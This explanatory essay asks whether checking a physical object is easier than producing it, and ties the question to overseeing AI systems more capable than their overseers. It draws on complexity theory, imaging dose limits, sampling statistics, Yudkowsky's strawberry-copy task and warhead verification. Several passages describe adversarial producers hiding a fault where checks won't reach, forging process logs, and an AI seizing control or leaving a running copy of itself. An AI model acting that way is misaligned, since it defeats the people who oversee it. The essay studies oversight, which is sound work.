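# Whether checking a physical artifact is easier than producing it

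## What it means to check a made object, and why P versus NP is only a partial guide

Verification, or checking, is deciding whether a thing meets a stated requirement. Generation, or producing, is making a thing that meets it, which includes working out how. Checking often looks easier. Plans for overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers rely on this difference, since people who could never have designed a turbine or vaccine might still be able to tell whether one produced by an AI is any good.

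Much of the confidence behind such plans comes from computer science, where the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution is the subject of an open question, P versus NP. But computer scientists check strings of symbols, so their theory leaves out the measurements that someone has to take before anyone can judge a physical object such as a turbine.

Even among everyday tasks, the gap between the work of producing something and the work of checking it varies a lot. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about which tasks AI systems can easily learn, gives several examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. The diet is the only one of the three that is harder to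 check than to produce, and the only one where the checker has to measure something in the physical world.

### P, NP and certificates

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some of the digits already in place. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. This can be slow, because a digit that seems to fit may cause a clash twenty moves later. Checking a finished grid means reading 27 short lists (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) and confirming that the original digits are unchanged. For larger versions of the puzzle, such as 16 by 16 or 25 by 25, the work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. No known method solves all of them in a time bounded by a fixed power of the number of cells.

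P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of n symbols the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short extra string that an algorithm can use to confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. When the answer is "no", no string passes the check. For the question "does this puzzle have a solution?", the filled-in grid is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. It is still open, though most researchers expect the answer to be no. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the October 2026 refutation of the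 Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about one NP problem that is stronger than P ≠ NP, does not settle the question, because the new algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general.

By definition, a problem is in NP only if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. A proof that P and NP differ would therefore show that some problems with quick checks can't be solved quickly. It would not show whether a particular task, such as making a safe vaccine, has a quick check.

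### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in 2022 and added an example in which checking is harder than producing. The requirement is that a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it halts.

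Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Making one is easy, because the maker can pile the sand to twelve inches. Checking seems hard only if someone brings a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, which would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But the checker doesn't have to judge that pile and can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, if someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts when it finds one, the checker should send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

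A checker can ask the producer for a certificate, which is extra information that makes the object easier to check. For example, a producer can make a large semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes, by picking two large primes and multiplying them. A checker who receives only the product faces a factoring problem, for which nobody has published a fast method on ordinary computers. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick primality test on each. The producer already knows the primes from making the number, so the checker can make supplying them a condition of acceptance.

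Wentworth replied that the halting example was not really about borderline cases. Checking gets hard when the checker's method has to work on every possible input, especially when an adversary chooses the input. Sending unclear cases back helps less against an adversary, who looks for cases that seem clear but are wrong. Wentworth applied the same reasoning to Christiano's everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error, and that fraud is easy to catch only if catching some of it is enough.

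Christiano agreed that showing arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He thought nearly all of the difficulty arises because an attacker needs to hide only one flaw, while the defender has to check everywhere. But he thought a meaningful chance of catching a fault was enough to make delegation work. He also thought that flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, so he emphasizes using AI to help find them. His evidence included entries from a contest to write malicious code that looks innocent, which laypeople could see through fairly quickly once someone showed them the trick. Wentworth replied that flaws nobody can recognise would be missing from any list of examples. Christiano answered that people can confirm a flaw by its consequences, even if they cannot follow the argument for it. For example, Alice can show that a program has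 a security hole by breaking in.

How easily a physical object can be checked depends heavily on whether its maker can exceed the requirement by a wide margin. A maker who can build an object six inches tall can usually build it twelve inches tall, and a checker can see at a glance that twelve exceeds six. The requirement "contains nothing harmful" can't be exceeded this way, because an object with no hidden additions can't be made to have fewer. A checker who wants the object to be more obviously clean is therefore asking for a different change or for more evidence, such as a simpler design, a transparent casing, or records of how the maker built it (process evidence). Makers can sometimes provide these, but doing so often reduces the performance for which the customer wanted the object.

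### Why "nothing harmful" is a different kind of claim

Someone who has solved a puzzle can prove that it has a solution by showing the filled-in grid. No single grid can prove that a puzzle has no solution, because that claim covers every possible way of filling the grid. Computer scientists put questions like "Does this puzzle have no solution?" in a class called co-NP. A "no" answer to a co-NP question has a short certificate, in this case a solved grid, but most computer scientists suspect that many of these questions have no short certificate for "yes".

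"This object contains something harmful" is a claim of the first kind. Its certificate is a location and a description, such as a wire three millimetres below the left-hand edge that isn't in the drawing. "This object contains nothing harmful" is a claim of the second kind because it covers every place in the object, so an honest maker has no location to point to as proof. One participant in the 2022 discussion gave a software example, in which showing someone a plan that hides no secret message does not make it easy for them to confirm that it hides none.

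Checking an object only partly resembles a co-NP problem, so theorems about co-NP should not be assumed to apply. A checker could in principle visit every place in a finite object in time proportional to the number of places, which is about as easy as problems get by the standards of complexity theory. But complexity classes sort problems by how the work grows as inputs get larger without limit, and a problem's class may reveal almost nothing about the work needed for an input of a given size. In an extreme case, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that any computer could hold. Similarly, a full inspection of an object may take decades or burn the object up, even though the theory classes it as easy.

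Many safety claims also contain a second "for all", which mapping every place in the object does not address. A drug has to be harmless in every patient who takes it, and a machine part has to hold under every load it will meet. Even a complete picture of the structure does not by itself show how the object will behave under conditions nobody has tried. From here on, "hidden property" means a property that no routine test shows and that is found only when someone looks for it.

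### From strings to objects

A person checking a proof has the whole proof to read. Its symbols are unambiguous, every checker reads the same ones, copies are free and perfect, and reading does no damage. None of this is true of a physical object. Its checker has to measure it with instruments, each of which has a resolution, the size of the smallest feature it can distinguish. Every measurement takes time and money. Some measurements alter what they measure, and a destructive test ruins the specimen, so it can't be used afterward.

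Certificates are also less useful for physical objects. A producer can attach a mathematical proof that a design will work, and the checker can confirm the proof in seconds. But the proof covers only the design, and no written certificate can show by itself that the object matches it.

For strings, checking can never be much harder than solving, because a checker can always solve the problem afresh and accept on that basis. A checker of objects who builds a second turbine from the same drawings still has to compare the two, which takes the same instruments as checking the first. An answer key also helps only partly. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that preparation can make checking much easier, since anyone with the key can mark a mathematics competition. For an object, the key is either a specification, which is a written or measured description that the object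 should match, or a reference object, which is a specimen that the checker already trusts. With either one, the checker knows what to look for but still has to examine the object.

How much looking? Divide an object of volume V into little cubes with sides equal to the resolution r, and the number of volume elements is

N = V / r³.

A one-centimetre cube of material contains 10¹² elements at a resolution of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). At 100 nanometres it contains 10¹⁵, and at 10 nanometres 10¹⁸. Each tenfold improvement in resolution multiplies the count by a thousand.

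*Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026) describes a method for speeding up X-ray imaging at a synchrotron, a building-sized source of very bright X-rays. In the faster of its demonstrations, the instrument mapped a cube 169 micrometres on a side, at a resolution of 335 nanometres, in 72 minutes. This is roughly 130 million elements, or 30,000 a second. Filling a one-centimetre cube would take about 207,000 such scans, or 28 years of uninterrupted beam time at the same pace. This estimate leaves out the time needed to cut the cube into pieces small enough for the beam.

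Instruments that fit in a company's own laboratory resolve less detail. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial X-ray tomography machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to one micrometre, and the chip industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging below 500 nanometres.

### The dose problem

A patient checker can wait for a slow measurement, but radiation damage is a harder limit. The X-rays or electrons used to make a detailed image also deposit energy in the specimen, and the energy needed rises steeply as the image gets sharper.

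Howells, Beetz and colleagues, in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage*, derived how steeply. Consider one small cube of side r that the checker wants to see against its background. Its effect on the beam has to stand out from the random flicker in the number of photons arriving, and the usual threshold, the Rose criterion, is a signal five times the noise. Now halve r. The face of the cube shrinks to a quarter of its area, so a quarter as many photons pass through it. The cube is also half as thick, which halves its contrast, and since noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of photons, half the contrast calls for four times as many. Four times four is sixteen. Written out, the number of photons per unit area N₀ must satisfy N₀r² > 25/C², where the contrast C is proportional to r, and so

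dose ∝ 1 / r⁴.

A theorem from the 1970s shows that a three-dimensional map requires the same total dose as a single flat picture of the same resolution and statistical confidence. The fourth power therefore applies to whole volumes too.

Du and Jacobsen (2020), in *Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy*, ran a fuller calculation for protein in ice ten micrometres thick. The required dose rose by about twelve orders of magnitude as the resolution went from one micrometre to one nanometre. They compared it with doses that cause various kinds of damage. About 4.5 grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram) kills half the people exposed to it. Living hamster cells change shape immediately and dramatically at 120,000 grays, and the ice starts to bubble at around 10¹¹ grays.

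What matters to the checker is where the dose required crosses the dose the specimen can stand. Howells and colleagues collected measurements of the second quantity and found that, between 0.1 and 10 nanometres, it is roughly 10⁸ grays multiplied by the resolution in nanometres. Coarse features survive more radiation than fine ones. So as r shrinks, the requirement goes up as the fourth power while the tolerance goes down in proportion. For frozen biological material the two lines meet at about 10 nanometres. The situation beyond that point gets bad quickly: at 5 nanometres the requirement exceeds the tolerance about 32-fold, and at 1 nanometre about 100,000-fold. (Both figures extend the two fitted lines. Some of the team's own exposures followed a gentler law, with a power as low as 3.1.)

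Crystallographers can get atomic detail out of proteins because a crystal contains an enormous number of copies of one molecule. Each copy absorbs a tiny share of the radiation dose, and the picture is an average over all of them. Howells and colleagues put the reduction in dose per molecule at a factor of around 10⁸. Averaging doesn't help someone checking a single unusual object, or someone checking whether a million supposedly identical objects really are identical.

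More recent work has extended the practical limits, though finer resolution still requires a much higher dose. Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, imaged mouse brain tissue and found that samples in ordinary embedding resin lost mass and eventually fell apart in the beam. They switched to a resin developed for nuclear and aerospace use, cooled the samples to about 90 kelvin and wrote software to correct for warping. A dose of 1.8 × 10⁷ grays gave a resolution of 84 nanometres. Reaching 50 nanometres took a dose 21 times larger, compared with about 8 times under the fourth-power law alone. Their best result was 38 nanometres, in a block measuring 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres. The method is non-destructive in the sense that the fine structure survives imaging, but the tissue was already dead, stained with heavy metals and set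 in epoxy.

Metals and silicon tolerate radiation much better. Howells and colleagues expected the brightness of the X-ray source to be the limit for such materials, so the problem is again one of time. The number of photons the checker needs still follows the fourth-power law.

### What a sample can and cannot find

Checkers usually can't map an entire object, so they sample it. How well sampling works depends almost entirely on how the fault is distributed within it.

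Suppose first that a fault affects a fraction f of the volume elements, scattered throughout the object, as a badly mixed alloy might. A checker who examines k elements at random misses it only if all k happen to be sound, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

The size of the object appears nowhere in this formula. Now suppose instead that exactly one element out of N is wrong. The chance that it is among the k examined is

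k / N,

and here the size of the object is everything. This is the arithmetic behind a local addition, something extra confined to a small part of an object that otherwise matches its specification.

The one-centimetre cube has 10¹² elements at one-micrometre resolution, and a fault could affect 1% of them or just one.

| Elements examined | Chance of finding a fault in 1% of elements | Chance of finding a fault in one element |
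|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 299 | 95% | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1 in 1 billion |

The checker needs 299 readings for a 95% chance of finding the scattered fault, but 950 billion for the same chance of finding the single-element fault. Choosing sites cleverly does not close that gap if the fault could be anywhere. A predictable choice makes it worse, because an adversarial producer (one who shapes the object to pass the expected checks despite a fault) will put the fault at a site the checker is not expected to read.

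A harmful addition may have to be fairly large, however, which would make checking easier. If nothing smaller than 100 micrometres across could do any damage, the checker can scan the same cube at that coarser resolution, and N falls from 10¹² to a million. The checker therefore benefits from knowing the smallest thing that could cause harm, but the producer may know more about possible attacks.

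Both formulas also assume that an instrument detects any fault it lands on. Bosch and colleagues tested something close to this. After X-raying their tissue, they milled it away layer by layer under an electron microscope to see what it had contained, then asked people which small X-rayed volumes contained a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. In the larger of their two tests, the annotators found 65% of the volumes that did, and 80% of their positive calls were right. At a 65% detection rate, finding the scattered fault takes only about 460 readings instead of 299, but even a scan of the entire object misses the single-element fault about one time in three. False alarms are also a problem. Even at a rate of one per million elements, a scan of 10¹² elements produces a million false alarms and at most one genuine one.

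The same reasoning covers repeated tests, whether of many copies of a product or of many uses of one copy. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p, and the answer is close to 3/n. So zero failures in n tests means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. (The 299 readings above are the same rule run backwards: 3 divided by 1% is 300.)

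The 3/n rule requires a lot of testing when the acceptable failure rate is low. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that such cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same distance. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because even under aggressive assumptions existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to cover the distance.

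A clean record is only as reliable as the method used to look for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of medical studies, advises that before drawing conclusions from a count of zero, reviewers ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the researchers followed their patients. A two-year trial of any size will miss a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

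The rule also assumes that the tested items are a random sample from the same process as the rest. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 valves, tests 300 of them to destruction and sees no failures. The buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch is defective, but the batch could still contain nearly a hundred bad valves. If someone has sabotaged exactly one of the 10,000, the chance that the tests catch it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The tests also destroy the only valves the buyer can be certain about.

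## A strawberry copied cell by cell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long used an imaginary task to explain why he expects advanced AI to be hard to control. In it, someone asks an AI system to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then to do nothing else. He explained why he chose this task in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018).

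Nobody knows how to make two strawberries that are identical cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, but the result is clearly physically possible. The request also doesn't require settling any deep moral question, such as what a good life is. Yudkowsky guessed that getting an AI to put two such strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe is 90% of the work of aligning it, if not 99%.

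Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, explained what each part of the task would demonstrate. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires a capable AI. If the AI makes the copy when it could have done something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it accepts limits and lets people correct it or shut it down.

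A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, suggested a more sensible test, in which a robot enters a random home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. A defender of the strawberry test replied that making coffee is much too easy, partly because people can readily understand, oversee and verify the job. The strawberries are harder to verify, and how much harder depends on what "identical" means.

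### What has to match

The same critic complained that "identical on the cellular level" is not scientifically grounded. This seems right, because no standard lists which properties of a cell have to match, and there are at least four candidates.

| What has to match | What the checker has to measure |
|---|---|
| Position | The centre of every cell, to within a fraction of a cell's width |
| Shape | The wall around every cell, to about a micrometre or better |
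| Type | Whether each cell belongs to the skin, the flesh, a vein or a seed |
| Internal state | Which genes are active in each cell, and how much sugar, pigment and hormone it holds |

Position involves the least data. Suppose the cells of a ripe strawberry average 50 to 100 micrometres across. A fairly large fruit of 15 cubic centimetres then contains between 15 million and 120 million cells. A list of their centres needs three numbers per cell and would fit on a phone. Collecting the list is harder, because the checker has to image the whole fruit finely enough to tell each cell from its neighbours.

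Internal state is the hardest property to measure, because finding out which genes are active in a cell usually means breaking the cell open. Requiring it to match also conflicts with the wording of the task, since amounts of sugar and pigment are facts about molecules, which Yudkowsky left out. But if internal state doesn't count, a red strawberry and a white one with the same cells in the same places could pass as identical, because the colour comes from pigment molecules.

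Whichever property the checker picks, "identical" also needs a tolerance. Growers propagate strawberries from runners, so the plants of one variety are clones. If the same genome and the same general arrangement of tissues are enough, any box of strawberries from a shop contains two that qualify. If the tolerance is zero, nothing qualifies, because even the original changes within a minute as water moves between its cells. Yudkowsky presumably meant something in between. The choice of tolerance largely determines how hard the copy is to produce and to check.

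The wording has another gap, which a better microscope would not close. It requires the two strawberries to match each other, so anything present in both passes. An AI could hide the same microscopic device under the same seed of each fruit and still follow the instruction exactly. The checker couldn't rule this out by comparing the fruits with an ordinary strawberry, because ordinary strawberries differ in the position of practically every cell. The checker would need a specification of what strawberry cells may and may not contain. Even that would not cover a poison dissolved in the sap of one fruit, which could leave every cell in place and every wall unchanged.

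### Copying a strawberry that already exists

One way to make a matching pair is to copy an existing strawberry. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of his 1986 book on nanotechnology, Eric Drexler (2023) described machines that could make such a copy. "Disassemblers" would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record what they removed, layer by layer. A computer could then use the record to direct "assemblers", which would build objects by bonding a few atoms at a time, to make what Drexler called perfect copies. Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology* compares a disassembler to an archaeologist excavating a molecule atom by atom. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of either kind.

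This destroys the original strawberry, but the task doesn't require the original to survive. The producer can build two new strawberries from the recording, because they only have to match each other.

The two strawberries would not match atom for atom. Drexler noted that the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 10¹¹ operations because it proofreads. A 15-gram strawberry, treated as pure water, contains about 1.5 × 10²⁴ atoms. An assembler that placed one atom per operation with an error rate of one in 10¹¹ would misplace about 15 trillion of them. These errors, scattered through the fruit, would be far too small to affect the arrangement of cells, which is a good reason to leave molecules out of the requirement.

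The producer has to record the whole fruit, because an assembler can't build a region for which it has no data. The recording also has to capture every property that the requirement mentions, at a resolution fine enough to reproduce it. A mismatch could be anywhere, in any of those properties, so a checker who wants to accept the pair with confidence needs a scan with the same coverage and resolution as the producer's recording.

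The checker does more scanning than the producer. The producer scans the original once, however many copies are made, but the checker has to scan every copy. Checking two copies takes two scans, and checking a thousand would take a thousand.

The checker avoids the most work by not building anything, and so not having to invent an assembler. The checker can also see that the two fruits differ at a given spot without understanding what is there, just as inspectors can sometimes compare two objects without describing either. Bad pairs can also be quick to reject. If one strawberry weighs a gram more than the other, a kitchen scale is enough. But none of this shortens the scan that a good pair needs. Sampling can't replace that scan if only one cell out of 15 million is wrong, because a checker who looks at 299 cells has a chance of about 1 in 50,000 of including it.

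If the checker's instrument takes the strawberries apart, the check destroys them. The producer can make another pair from the recording, but nobody has checked that pair.

The producer's recording could spare the checker some of the work, because it commits the producer to a definite claim about every place in the fruit. The checker can take the recording first, then choose places and see whether each strawberry matches it there. If the producer made up a large part of the recording, these checks will quickly expose it. They will probably miss a single altered spot, because the checker is unlikely to choose it.

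The recording also contains only measurements of the original strawberry, which no longer exists, and nothing about how the assemblers later built the copy. A log of the assembly would be more relevant, but an adversarial producer who controls the machines that write the log can put anything in it.

Even an honest log may not help someone who doesn't understand the process. In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky imagined showing people in the Middle Ages a design for an air conditioner with a compressor. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it relies on physical laws they don't know. However, they could test a working one without understanding the design, by standing in front of it and feeling the cool air. A cell-by-cell match between two strawberries has no effect that people can feel, so the checker has to rely on the scan.

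### How long the scan would take

A 15 cm³ strawberry contains 1.5 × 10¹³ volume elements at a resolution of one micrometre and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ at 10 nanometres. Brain researchers already map soft tissue at roughly these scales, so their results give some idea of how much work a check would take.

For the coarser scale, the closest comparison is an X-ray scan of a complete mouse brain by Humbel, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Synchrotron radiation-based tomography of an entire mouse brain with sub-micron voxels*. The brain was too big for the camera's field of view, so they moved it through eight heights and made four 15-minute recordings at each, about eight hours in total. The scan produced 3.3 trillion volume elements, each 0.65 micrometres wide, and took up 6.6 terabytes. The actual resolution was a little worse than the element size suggests, since the finest line pattern the image could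 separate had a spacing of 1.7 micrometres.

Smaller samples have been X-rayed in finer detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a scan of a block of tissue measuring 300 by 200 by 1,000 micrometres, at a resolution better than 100 nanometres. A strawberry has the volume of 250,000 such blocks.

To see detail of around 10 nanometres, researchers still mostly slice the tissue and image it with electron microscopes. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for things like the wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the activity of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to supplying this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They cut about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting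 took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock so that they could stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to image 26,652 of the sections at a resolution of about four nanometres, producing two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images. Anything wholly within one of the other 1,320 sections is missing from the data.

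Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, estimated how long the same approach would take for a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres. A single microscope would need between 140 and 1,500 years, depending on the design. They calculated that $100 million would buy 200 microscopes of the fastest design, at about $500,000 each, and cut the time to about eight months. A 15 cm³ strawberry is 30 times as large as a mouse brain. The table scales the published rates to one strawberry, assuming that fruit is no harder to image than brain.

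| Method | Size of each volume element | Time for one strawberry | Data for one strawberry | Effect on the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scan, at the rate of the whole mouse brain | 0.65 µm in each direction | 5.5 days | 109 terabytes | Soaked in formaldehyde and alcohol |
| Five electron microscopes, at the rate of the cubic millimetre | About 4 × 4 × 40 nm | 8,000 years | 32 million terabytes | Cut into slices |
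| 200 of the fastest electron microscopes | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 nm | 21 years | 26 million terabytes | Cut into slices |

The X-ray figure is probably optimistic, because a strawberry is about three times as wide as a mouse brain and absorbs more of the beam. Even so, checking cell positions, and to some extent cell shapes, looks feasible with existing equipment. Checking two fruits would take 11 days. Nobody can produce a matching pair, so under this reading of "identical", checking is much easier than producing.

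At a resolution of 10 nanometres, imaging both strawberries with $100 million worth of microscopes would take 42 years, not including the time to analyse the images. Collins and colleagues put the price of hard disks at about $11 per terabyte. At that price, and with one byte per volume element, storing a map of one strawberry would cost $165 at one micrometre and $165 million at 10 nanometres.

Analysing the images may be even slower than taking them. Collins and colleagues consider it the bigger bottleneck, since no software can yet trace brain cells accurately enough without human correction. Bae and colleagues had people correct only a subset of the neurons in their cubic millimetre. Comparing strawberries might require less correction, because plant cells are blocky and have no long, thin branches to trace.

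Collins and colleagues also discuss a possible shortcut, expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed tissue in a gel and swell the gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the details. One version stretches tissue up to 24-fold in each direction. At that expansion, a three-centimetre strawberry would become a gel more than 70 centimetres across, and researchers would still have to slice it before imaging.

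### The fruit changes during the check

Any of these procedures would make a strawberry inedible. The mouse brain was dead before the X-ray scan began. Humbel and colleagues preserved it in formaldehyde, then moved it through five baths of increasingly strong alcohol to improve the contrast. By the time of the scan, it had shrunk by an average of 48% compared with the standard mouse brain atlas, and by more near the surface.

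If preparation shrank two identical strawberries in slightly different ways, the checker would find differences that were not there before. Software can correct for this by stretching one image until it fits the other. Humbel and colleagues did this to match their mouse brain to an atlas averaged from 1,675 other mice, and afterwards the landmarks in the two images were still 0.08 millimetres apart on average, about the width of a strawberry cell. Two near-perfect copies should be easier to line up. But software that can move cells to undo shrinkage can also move a misplaced cell into the right place, which could hide a real error from the checker.

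Leaving the fruit fresh creates other problems. Suppose a strawberry loses 1% of its volume by drying out during a scan lasting several days. Its width shrinks by a third of a percent, or about 100 micrometres for a fruit three centimetres across. At a resolution of one micrometre, the far side moves by a hundred volume elements during the scan. To keep the movement below one element, the fruit's volume would have to stay constant to about one part in 10,000. With only one instrument, the second strawberry also can't be scanned until more than five days after the first, so it will have aged more by then. Freezing both at the same moment would stop the aging, but ice crystals burst plant cells, which is why thawed strawberries are mushy.

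### Growing both from one programme

A commenter on LessWrong proposed making the pair without copying anything. The producer starts from two genetically identical ovules (the parts of a flower that become seeds) and grows them into fruits without a plant. Biologists have grown tomatoes from cultured flower ovaries, though the commenter expected strawberries to need much separate work. The producer strips the strawberry's genome to the minimum and keeps the fruits in the dark, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, with growth hormone supplied from outside. The cells might divide only in response to a flash of light. The producer debugs this "programmable strawberry" until it grows the same way every time, then grows two. The commenter guessed that the project would take a thousand people a hundred years, because it requires learning millions of small facts about strawberries rather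 than having any single great insight.

Another participant doubted that a fixed programme could work, because growth is chaotic and small differences between the fruits would build up. Getting from one cell to 15 million takes about 24 rounds of division, so a small error in position or timing that doubled at each round would end up 16 million times larger. The commenter agreed that the producer would have to observe and correct the cells throughout their growth. The corrections would probably have to be finer than a single cell, and might use light aimed at precise points inside the fruit or an inactive form of hormone that light activates.

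Another difficulty is that the flesh of a strawberry develops from the tip of the flower stalk, which belongs to the parent plant, and only the seeds develop from ovules. The producer therefore has to start with two matching pieces of stalk tissue. This again requires an initial scan, though of something only a few millimetres across.

So growing the pair replaces one complete scan with continuous measurement of living tissue, which is harder in some ways. For example, if the dose law that Howells and colleagues derived for frozen biological material extends to coarser scales, an X-ray image at one micrometre needs about 10 grays. One such image every hour for a month adds up to 7,200 grays. Food companies use roughly 100 grays to stop potatoes from sprouting, so the monitoring would stop the growth it was meant to steer.

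Light does much less harm, but it doesn't get far into tissue. Before Bae and colleagues sliced up their cubic millimetre of brain, they imaged it in the living mouse, using a laser microscope and neurons engineered to glow. Their final map of the living tissue went 0.67 millimetres deep, with pixels two micrometres wide. The outermost 0.67 millimetres of a round 15 cm³ strawberry contain only about an eighth of its volume. A producer who was already redesigning the genome might be able to make the fruit more transparent, or build sensors into its cells.

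In this version, the checker needs less than the producer. The producer must measure both fruits hundreds of times while they grow. The checker needs only one scan of each at the end and does not have to keep them alive. The commenter guesses that production takes 100,000 person-years, compared with 11 days of scanning to check cell positions.

The producer's records are also better evidence here than a disassembler's recording, because they describe the two strawberries on the plate. If the sensors followed every cell until the last day, their final readings already amount to the check. A checker who installed the sensors, or who can compare a random selection of the readings with an independent instrument, has good reason to believe the records. If the producer supplied everything, the records are worth little more than the producer's word. Even accurate sensors record only what they were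 designed to detect, so a sensor that tracks cell walls provides no information about what is dissolved inside the cells.

### "Do nothing else"

The last part of the instruction is there because Yudkowsky worried that an AI determined to get the strawberries onto the plate would find it convenient to build more superintelligences, prevent anyone from shutting it down, or surround the strawberries with giant fortresses, since each of these makes success a little more certain. A comment in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* explains how this could follow from an innocent goal. Copying a strawberry may take decades of new technology, and a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin the project. If the AI is more likely to succeed by taking over the world than by leaving people in charge, its best plan includes taking over.

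Critics have also objected to this part of the wording because an AI can't literally affect nothing else. The atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and even research done entirely in simulation uses electricity. Defenders answered that people could put all the necessary resources into a room, or even a football stadium, and require the AI not to steer events outside it. Another objection was that an AI with good values might fail on purpose, since it would have to stand by while 1.8 people die every second. If so, a failure would not show that the AI was badly designed.

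Whatever the exact boundary, examining the strawberries can't show whether the AI stayed within it. The same two strawberries could be on the plate whether the AI has stopped or has left a copy of itself running on a computer in another country. Any test that examines only the fruit must give the same result in both cases, however fine its resolution.

A checker would have to look at the rest of the world for evidence. If the work took place in a sealed room, the checker could fairly easily find out what went in and out, how much power the equipment used, and what passed over the network. This process evidence covers only the routes that someone thought to monitor. An AI could also have influence through the people who worked with it, and a network log would not show that one of them had agreed to do it a favour later. The instruction also has no end date, so the checker would have to keep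 watching indefinitely.

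## Nuclear warheads compared without revealing their design

Comparing two strawberries cell by cell requires a detailed map of each. Arms-control researchers have looked for a way to compare two nuclear warheads without giving the checker any map, because the country that owns the warheads (the host) keeps their design secret.

Past agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could tally by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover battlefield weapons and warheads in storage, and might require the host country to dismantle some. The host could then hand over convincing fakes and keep the real warheads. The inspector has to rule this out without learning how the warheads work, since the details could help another country improve its own weapons or prepare countermeasures.

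### Attributes, references and information barriers

One approach is to check attributes, a few properties that both sides agree a warhead must have. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes it as confirming only that an item contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass) was within limits. This method doesn't require a classified object for comparison. But the host knows the thresholds, and so knows exactly which fakes will pass, such as a plain lump of suitable plutonium that is heavy enough.

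The alternative is to compare each item with a "template" or "golden warhead", a warhead that the inspector already believes is real. A fake then has to match a real warhead in everything the instrument measures. But a measurement detailed enough to be useful would also reveal the design.

The usual proposal for protecting such measurements is an information barrier, a system that measures the warhead, analyses the data automatically and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that it will leak the data, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever is in the container. Philippe, Barak and Glaser note in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that people who work on these systems usually conclude that the host would have to supply the equipment. The host can then be fairly sure that nothing leaks, but the inspector finds it very hard to rule out a hidden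 switch, and can't examine the device afterwards because it has processed secret data. The barrier therefore creates a second checking problem, since someone has to show that its electronics contain nothing harmful.

### Topping up the detectors

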